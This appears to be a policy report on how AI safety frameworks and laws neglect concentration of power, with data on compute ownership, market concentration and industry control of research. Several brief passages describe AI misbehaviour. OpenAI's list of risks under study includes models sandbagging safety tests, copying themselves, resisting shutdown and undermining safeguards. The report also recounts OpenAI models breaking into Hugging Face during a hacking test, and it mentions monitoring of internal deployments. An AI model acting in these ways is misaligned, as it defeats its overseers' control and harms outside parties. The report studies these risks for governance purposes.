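OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. The first two are mainly about misuse. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against malicious users before releasing it. The third covers a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. OpenAI fears that progress could outpace its ability to oversee its systems. Such a speed-up would also give the company a large lead over everyone else, but the framework does not treat that lead as a danger.

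OpenAI keeps another list of capabilities it is still studying. One entry is nuclear and radiological weapons, but the other four are things a model might do by itself: work towards a harmful goal without human direction, deliberately underperform in safety tests, copy itself and resist shutdown, or undermine its safeguards.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that its earlier *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

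Harmful manipulation comes closest to concentration of power, because it includes election interference and other campaigns that undermine democratic processes. But OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely on monitoring after release rather than on tests beforehand. The framework also applies mainly to released models, and it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight mechanisms. If an executive secretly used an unreleased model to rig an election, that would fit the description of harmful manipulation, but the framework's risk assessment might not cover it.

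Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Automated research concerns Anthropic partly because very fast progress in fields such as weapons or energy could upset the global balance of power. However, the policy ties this concern to what a model can do, not to who owns it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, along with accelerated AI research and misaligned models.

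Other developers have made similar choices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, most frameworks focus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation. Even critics of the frameworks may overlook their failure to cover concentration of power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft's framework only 25 per cent for its coverage of known risks, but the omissions it singled out were persuasion and loss of control.

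### What the laws and codes count

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires signatories to assess four systemic risks, the same four that OpenAI lists in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the Code's underlying idea of systemic risk is much broader. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer (METR, 2025), and an earlier version of it drew mainly on the Code's third draft. The sample counts a risk as systemic if it could foreseeably do widespread damage to people's health, safety or basic rights, to public security, or to society as a whole.

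A company that escaped all effective control could plausibly harm fundamental rights and society at large. The final Code gives concentration of power as an example of the other risks developers should consider beyond the required four. This is only a small exception to the general silence on the subject, because a developer must assess cyber offence for every model the Code covers, but can consider concentration of power, conclude that its model poses no such systemic risk, and do nothing more.

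California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

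Most routes to concentrated power fall outside this definition. A group could take over a government without killing 50 people or destroying any property, and influence could shift gradually to a few companies without any single incident. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover mass surveillance that an elected leader lawfully ordered. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise focuses on weapons and on serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention.

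The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a wider scope because it is meant to inform governments, not to bind anyone. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2025 edition had a section on market concentration and the danger of relying on a few suppliers, a topic close to concentration of power. That topic is less prominent in the 2026 edition, where the systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

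| Instrument | Misuse | Loss of control and related risks | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | AI self-improvement; several autonomous behaviours under study | No |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation | Loss of control | No, though manipulation includes undermining democracy |
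| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage by AI, automated research | Partly, through the balance of power |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Misalignment, accelerated AI research | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Only as an example of other risks to consider |
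| California, SB 53 | CBRN weapons | Unsupervised crimes and cyberattacks, evading control | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | CBRN weapons | Unsupervised crimes | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons | Loss of control | Not as a risk with its own section |

The columns overlap somewhat. Criminals could use a model to commit crimes without supervision, and a model that had escaped control could launch a cyberattack.

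The pattern extends beyond Western companies and regulators. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include many Chinese companies and universities, sorts the risks of frontier AI into five areas. It places misuse and crime among the most pressing, along with threats to reliable information and critical systems. Another area covers "social cognition and structural risks", but the executive summary mentions only effects on employment and education there. The paper also leaves out military uses of AI, which are one of the more obvious ways to acquire power by force.

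### Does misuse dominate?

These documents clearly give misuse priority over concentration of power. Every instrument in the table covers some form of misuse, but none gives concentration of power a threshold or a required test of its own. Misuse does not have the same priority over loss of control, which every instrument also covers in some form.

A list of risks is only a rough guide to how much effort each one receives, and recent spending suggests that loss of control has become more important. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then began to rewrite its *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates back to 2023, and paused some training for two weeks, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. Constantin (2026),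 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing cost of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company thought it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access and was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model used tools. The monitoring could incidentally expose an employee who used a model for his own ends. But OpenAI presents it as a way to catch the model's mistakes and unsafe behaviour, and the people who run the company also run the monitoring.

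Some developers also tell their models not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, but they do so in documents on model behaviour that are separate from their main safety instruments. Critics can therefore fairly say that those instruments neglect concentration of power, but not that AI safety as a whole is about misuse.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

Only a few companies train frontier models, while many more build on them, sell the chips or use the results. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined which AI risks the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. The sample was the 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025, plus another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

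The researchers gathered 539 documents, including AI policies, sustainability reports and an annual report from every company. They also emailed the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied. They searched the documents for passages about AI and used a language model to compare each passage with a list of 24 risks. Human reviewers then checked the result for each company and risk. A company received credit for a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

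None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged "power centralization", while 35 per cent acknowledged "weapons & cyberattacks". Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 16 per cent acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks and none acknowledged power centralization, although given the sample size, the true figure for power centralization could be as high as 2.7 per cent. In an earlier survey, experts had placed both among the five most severe risks.

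The study's single category for weapons and cyberattacks complicates this comparison. A bank that warns its investors about hackers using AI counts the same as a company that worries about engineered pathogens, and the bank's concern is probably much more common. More of the largest 100 companies acknowledged discrimination (41 per cent) than misuse or any other risk, and only 2 per cent acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination, two acknowledged misaligned AI, and none acknowledged power centralization. Large companies in general thus neglect loss of control almost as much as concentration of power, unlike companies that write frontier safety frameworks.

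Saeri and colleagues point to earlier research showing that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that fall on other people. This fits the results well, since fraud and cyberattacks cost a company money, while concentrated power may be very profitable for the company that has it. It fits less well for the many companies that would depend on a few AI suppliers and could suffer if those suppliers raised prices or withdrew service. Some of them may have described this as an ordinary vendor risk, which the study would not have counted unless they linked it to AI.

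The study also measured what companies said rather than what they did. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risk, but they rarely explained which risk it addressed. The sample included only listed companies, so it left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, three of the developers whose power is most at issue.

### Why the lists leave out concentration

One explanation for the focus on misuse is that developers can test a model for it. For example, they can give it laboratory problems to see whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. The model would get the same score whether one company kept it secret or a thousand used it, so testing it can't show whether power is concentrated. That depends on who else has a similar model and what courts, rivals and voters can do.

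OpenAI's published criteria support this explanation. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it has a plausible path to causing harm, tests can measure it, the harm would be severe, people could not already cause that harm with older tools, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. An AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI in place of the many human supporters it would once have needed, could plausibly meet most of these conditions, though the relevant capabilities would be hard to measure. It might also not count as severe, since OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A bloodless coup that left the economy intact would not meet that definition, even if it were irreversible.

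The second obstacle comes from OpenAI's choice to count deaths and dollars, not from testing. OpenAI could have counted the permanent loss of political rights as well. Developers have also listed some risks that are hard to measure. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control and harmful manipulation, although OpenAI admits in it that its thresholds for most loss-of-control risks are exploratory and that it is still at an early stage with harmful manipulation. A developer could similarly list concentration of power and rely on rules about its own conduct until better measures existed.

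A less charitable explanation is self-interest, since developers write the frameworks and a section on concentrated power would have to constrain them. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, overseen by a board committee. This arrangement makes much more sense when the danger is a terrorist among the customers than when it is the leaders. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, likewise notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's safety roadmap and risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

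In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the authority to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This constrains management, but the reports cover the dangers of Anthropic's models more than the company's own power.

Self-interest also can't easily explain the laws. Independent experts drafted the EU Code and legislators passed SB 53, and their lists of risks are nearly the same as the companies'. If developers had left out concentration of power mainly to protect themselves, one would expect outsiders to add it back, but the Code barely does and SB 53 doesn't. However, companies had been publishing frameworks since 2023, and regulators borrowed a good deal from them, so an omission that suited the companies could have passed into law without anyone deciding on it. Companies also lobbied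 over both texts. The evidence doesn't clearly distinguish between these explanations.

The best defence of leaving concentration of power out of AI safety practice is that other institutions already deal with it. Competition authorities can break up or restrain monopolies, and constitutions divide authority among governments, legislatures and courts. Engineers who test models for biological risk have no special expertise in competition or constitutional law, and many people would be uneasy if a software company took it upon itself to protect the constitution.

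People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a late 2026 statement in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, relied partly on this kind of check, arguing that competition helps prevent power from concentrating in a single organisation. Competition does help with that, but four or five competing companies could still hold a great deal of power over everyone else.

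Existing law also has gaps in how it limits concentrated power over AI. In the United States, a company that gains a monopoly by making a better product has generally not broken competition law, and a better model is the most likely route to dominance in AI. Constitutions mainly bind governments, and they depend on officials and soldiers refusing unlawful orders, but obedient AI systems might not refuse them.

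The defence would also exclude misuse from AI safety frameworks, because murder, hacking and the possession of biological weapons are already crimes, with police forces and treaties to deal with them. Developers and legislators include them anyway, on the grounds that AI might overwhelm existing protections. Anyone who accepts that reasoning for biological weapons needs a further argument to reject it for coups and monopolies. The difficulty of testing is part of such an argument, since a framework built around a model's capabilities is a poor tool for governing its owner. But that is a reason to write different rules for owners, which these developers and legislators have mostly not done.

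## Who can train frontier models and who can use them

Researchers study how power over AI models is distributed by counting the chips that do the computing, tracing who buys and rents them, and comparing the models that result. Testing a model can't show this distribution. Many of the newest figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that draws on company accounts, customs records and satellite images. Most are estimates, because companies disclose little. Computing power is usually given in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the peak computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.

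### Chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a bank's estimate that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) in early 2024. That figure leaves out AI chips that are not GPUs, notably Google's TPUs. With those included, Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of all AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

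Google's chips, called TPUs, have become a serious alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's production partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs that year. But a customer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures both firms' chips. Korinek and Vipra point out that several companies are near-monopolists at their own stage of the supply chain.

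China has a more varied market because American export controls keep out Nvidia's best products. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia had 34 per cent of the country's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. But Huawei's most powerful chip delivers about half the performance of an H100, and Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

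### Owners and tenants

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are the five largest "hyperscalers", companies that run data centres on a very large scale. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nvidia depends on its customers too, since the largest four or five provide about half of its data-centre revenue.

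Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of AI computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to 15 per cent. Their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity, and companies publicise their machines less than governments do, so the real shift may have been larger. The most expensive government systems cost $600 million each, compared with $7 billion for Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Tennessee.

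The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX.

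| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 16 million were in operation worldwide at the time, so these five developers were using less than 40 per cent of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) likewise puts their share at under half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to models for images, biology and robotics, and to the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts. A lot of hardware therefore exists outside the frontier companies,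 but it is scattered among many users, and a frontier training run needs a large amount at once.

The leaders' share may grow quickly. The same article gives what its author calls a naïve illustration, in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of the world's computing power and expand a third faster than the world as a whole. They would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. Growing at that rate would be extremely expensive, because worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

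Renting also makes competitors dependent on one another. Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus data centre and part of the second from SpaceX for up to $15 billion a year, and it rents chips from Google. Both companies have AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Their contracts stop them from cutting Anthropic off at will, and they would lose a lot of rent if they did, but they could still decline to renew.

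### The largest sites and the cost of training

In November 2026 the AI data centre with the most electrical capacity was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. The second Colossus had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI warns that only about 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real order of the top three could easily be different.

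Electrical capacity is also an imperfect guide to computing power, because some chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists the second Colossus as the world's largest site by computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites built for Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record. The lead has passed only among this small group of very rich companies, and none has kept it for long.

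The cost of a single training run is harder to establish. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Pilz and colleagues cite research that found total training costs grew 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, a comparable run in 2026 would cost about $1.8 billion. This is only an extrapolation, but it fits Konwinski's statement that a new version of a frontier model costs billions.

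A newcomer would need much more money than one training run costs. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research and development computing power for experiments rather than final training runs, so a developer also has to pay for experiments, including those that fail. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. Part of that computing will serve customers, but a company without customers would have no revenue to pay for the rest.

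Pilz and colleagues projected that, if past trends continued, a leading supercomputer in 2030 would have $200 billion of hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They thought companies could find the money and the chips but would struggle to supply that much power at a single site. Developers may instead spread a training run across several sites, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done already. That would make a company's total computing power more important relative to the size of its largest site.

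### The split between countries

In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the supercomputer performance in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, China had 15 per cent, and the European Union had about a seventeenth as much as the United States. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI*, which used a different method based on customs records and included the chips that China makes itself, estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

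China's figure is the less certain of the two. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat their count of Chinese systems as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

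Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, these chips provide about a fifth of China's supply and about a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. ChinaTalk doubted whether the department would enforce the rule.

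The American government therefore has a lot of influence over who can train a frontier model, even though it trains none of the leading ones. Friendly countries such as France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have invested in their own AI infrastructure, but Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could block their supply of chips if these projects threatened its lead.

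### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopolist has 100 per cent of the market, so the index is 100², or 10,000. With a hundred equal firms, it is 100. If four developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is 3,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

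The index depends heavily on what counts as the market. To assess who can train frontier models, we can treat the five developers in the table as the whole market, and their shares of computing power then give an index of about 2,200. To assess who can use AI for any purpose, the market should include all the AI computing power in operation. The same five developers then contribute only about 330 points, and thousands of smaller users would add very little. The guidelines are about sales, so their threshold applies only roughly in either case.

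The index also does not account for shared suppliers or other links between firms. In the example with four developers, it is 3,000 whether each has its own chip supplier or all four buy from the same one, even though a single supplier could delay all four at once. That dependence appears only in a separate calculation for chips, where Nvidia's 60 per cent share alone contributes 3,600 points. Investments also link apparent rivals. For example, Amazon and Google's owner, Alphabet, have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

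The index can also be low when the barrier to entry is high. Fourteen equal developers would give an index of about 714, well below the threshold, even if no other developer could ever enter the market. The index doesn't measure quality either. China's chip market is less concentrated than the world's, but mainly because its developers can't legally buy the best chips.

### Why training tends to concentrate

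Korinek and Vipra begin with costs. Training a model is a large fixed cost, which a developer pays once no matter how many people use the model, and answering each request costs relatively little. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of serving one customer and q the number of customers, the average cost per customer is F/q + c. This average falls as q rises, which economists call economies of scale.

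Suppose two companies each spend $2 billion to train equally good models, and each spends $60 a year to serve a customer. In the first year, the larger company has 100 million customers and an average cost of $80 per customer, while the smaller one has 10 million customers and an average cost of $260. If both charge $100 a year, the larger company makes a profit of $2 billion, enough to train another model at the same price. The smaller one loses $1.6 billion and has to persuade investors to cover the loss.

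The advantage is smaller than for ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Only about half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and training in 2025. The other half served customers, and that cost grows with every new user. But a developer benefits from economies of scope, because the same model can check code, plan a holiday and edit a report, so each new use helps pay for the original training.

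The scarcity of skilled researchers and data makes entry even harder. Researchers want to work where there is plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leading companies. Data has also become less freely available. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked the program OpenAI uses to collect text from the web. A developer that had collected such text earlier would have an advantage over one starting now.

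Korinek and Vipra's main fear is that the market will tip, as many markets for online platforms did. When that happens, many companies lose money for years in the hope of dominance, most give up, and the survivors raise their prices. They find the comparison only partly convincing. People join a social network because their friends are there, but a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. Habit does keep customers from switching, and their conversations provide some useful training data, though Korinek and Vipra don't consider that data the main source of improvement. They also worry that a developer with better models could use them to build the next ones faster, which is the concern most relevant to seizures of power.

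Rising training costs don't necessarily reduce the number of developers. If the industry earns $12 billion a year after running costs, it can support six developers that each spend $2 billion a year on training. If each has to spend $4.8 billion, it can support only two. But if the industry's surplus also triples to $36 billion, it can support seven. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or revenue would grow faster. Revenue has since grown very fast for at least one developer, Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. This shows that the market can pay for very expensive models, but it doesn't show that the market will support more developers.

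### How close the competition is

One forecast of monopoly is already out of date. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later, 14 companies had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two answers and choose the better one. The top model would have beaten the second in only about 52 per cent of comparisons and the fifth in about 57 per cent. Anthropic briefly held first place that March. In August Google took it from OpenAI, which released an update and regained it within a week.

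The leading developers have stayed close since then. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observed in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Users may well notice a gap of that size, but anyone with enough hardware can run a model nearly as good as the best without paying to train it.

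Competition has also made AI much cheaper. Within 18 months of releasing GPT-4, OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 per cent while improving its model. Korinek and Vipra wrote that the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. More recently, demand has raised some costs, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30 per cent in early 2026. This hurts small developers most, since they have no long-term contracts or chips of their own.

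New companies can still enter the market. xAI had one of the top three models on the leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Stanford HAI counted 30 notable models from Chinese organisations in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States. Smaller models have also improved. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

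The evidence of successful entry is weaker outside the United States and China. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, a French company in which Microsoft has invested. But Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train notable models. Even in China, the six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some newcomers have also struggled to remain independent. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in 2024, and xAI is now part of SpaceX.

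### Rivalry at the top and exclusion below

Close competition among a few companies can shut everybody else out. When one developer releases a better model, its rivals spend more on their next ones, which also raises the price of joining them. xAI's success fits this pattern, because it entered with the backing of Elon Musk, one of the world's richest men, and built what was then the largest AI supercomputer. Its entry doesn't show that a university or a small country could do the same.

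Competition protects customers better than it protects would-be developers. A customer who dislikes OpenAI's prices or rules can move to Anthropic or Google, but switching helps little if all three adopt the same restriction or a government imposes one on them. The customer would then have to use an open-weight model, about four months behind the frontier. Open-weight models are therefore an important check, but a fragile one, because most of their developers are Chinese companies that could stop publishing new versions.

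The comparison in months could also mislead, because how much power a four-month lead gives a developer depends on what it can do in that time. The lead matters little if models improve slowly, but if they improve very quickly, it might leave rivals with far weaker systems. Cotra argues that this could happen once AI systems do most AI research, so today's close race is only limited reassurance about the future.

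### What the public can use and what the developers can use

OpenAI's products have around a billion users, so access to advanced AI is broad in one sense. But these users get the public version, while approved customers may have fewer restrictions and a developer's own staff may have a newer model that outsiders cannot use. Outsiders can test the public version, but it is much harder for them to find out how much more an unrestricted version could do, and they may not know that an unreleased one exists.

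80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models internally without releasing them to the public. Comparisons between released models leave out this period of internal use. If a company uses a new closed model for three months before releasing it, and a comparable open-weight model follows four months later, people who rely on open weights are seven months behind the company's staff. The three-month figure is hypothetical, and the actual delay probably varies a good deal between models.

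Competition tends to shorten the time a company uses a new model internally before releasing it, because a company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a rival. Safety testing and government delays lengthen that time. If the company keeps using the model internally, these delays give its staff an advantage over the public. 80,000 Hours warns that access to the best systems could become very limited if those systems become more dangerous or if competition weakens.

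Staff can also use far more computing power than a customer can. About half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, or some 870,000 H100-equivalents, would have gone to its own research and training, and the other half to serving users. Split equally among a billion users, that second half is about one H100-equivalent per 1,150 people. The comparison is rough, since users are not all active at once and much of the company's own share goes to training new models, not running finished ones. But a developer can run thousands of copies of a model on one project, which few customers could afford even if they had the same model.

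Stanford HAI reports that frontier companies have stopped disclosing how many parameters their models have, although outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training. Outsiders have no comparable way to find out what a company's staff can do with a model it hasn't released. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, and she accepts that a third party would have to verify compliance.

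## Who decides what AI research gets done

A developer's private lead in computing power and models also affects which questions other people can study. The field's research agenda results from thousands of separate decisions about whom to hire, which experiments get chips, who may examine a model, what staff may publish and which proposals win grants. The companies that train frontier models make many of these decisions, including some about research into the safety of their own products.

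### How companies came to lead

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's growing share of AI research in a 2023 paper in *Science*. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* sets out their results. Companies recruited 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70 per cent in 2020, compared with 30 to 40 per cent in the life sciences. Their hiring of AI professors from American universities grew eightfold after 2006.

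Researchers who stayed at universities had far fewer resources. In 2021 companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, and Canada's public computing service could meet only about 20 per cent of academic demand for GPUs. By 2022 companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model on 90 per cent of 20 standard tests, up from 26 per cent in 2013. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced over 90 per cent of notable models in 2025. Their share of publications grew much more slowly. In 2020, 38 per cent of papers at the top AI conferences had a co-author from industry, up from 22 per cent in 2000.

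Building the best models also gives companies influence over basic science. In many fields universities do the basic research and companies apply it, but in AI the two overlap. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and companies put it into products almost at once. Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution* includes Ahmed's remark to the Financial Times that many researchers his team had spoken to had abandoned lines of work because they felt they couldn't compete with industry. This is direct evidence that a shortage of chips and engineers changes what people study, although "many" isn't a count.

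Companies also decide what their staff may publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's public papers between 2023 and 2024. It cites a report that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons, though the company's shift from pure research towards products probably explains part of the fall. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the developers that no longer disclose details such as training code, dataset sizes and training time for some of their largest models, according to United Nations University. Fudan University reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40. Researchers who don't know what data went into a model will struggle to explain why it fails.

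Industry has less influence over grants. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded 0.6 per cent of AI papers in 1998, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Public and non-profit institutions remained the main funders. But a public grant does not give researchers access to a closed model's weights, and it rarely pays for computing on a scale close to a frontier developer's.

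### Academic computing power

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 5,889 papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks. They identified these among nearly 35,000 papers that eight leading conferences had accepted between 2022 and 2024, and used a language model to extract details of chips and funding. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs used, so they also surveyed 229 lead authors about 312 papers.

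The median accepted paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46, so a few projects must have used far more. In the survey, the median project lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running continuously for that long would provide about 12,000 GPU-hours. The roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI probably had for research and training at the end of 2025 could do the same work in under a minute. This compares one project with a whole company, and 46 per cent of the authors whose answers could be compared with their papers had used more GPUs than they published, but neither fact comes close to explaining the gap.

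Academics still wrote most of the papers, 4,851 compared with 1,425 from industry. But only 13 per cent of all the papers concerned pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, and those papers used significantly more GPUs than the others. Nearly half of all the papers were about running finished models. Researchers used Meta's Llama models, which have open weights, more than any others.

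Computing power only partly explains this pattern, since there are also many interesting questions to study about finished models. Hao and colleagues also found no strong link between how much computing power a paper used and whether its senior author worked in a university or a company. This is probably because companies publish their small projects and keep many of the largest ones private.

### What company safety research leaves out

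Strauss and colleagues asked whether companies study the risks that matter most once people are using their products. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit in proportion to each institution's number of authors.

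By this count, safety research made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Most of the companies' safety research was about how to train models to behave well and how to test them before release. Research on bias came mainly from universities.

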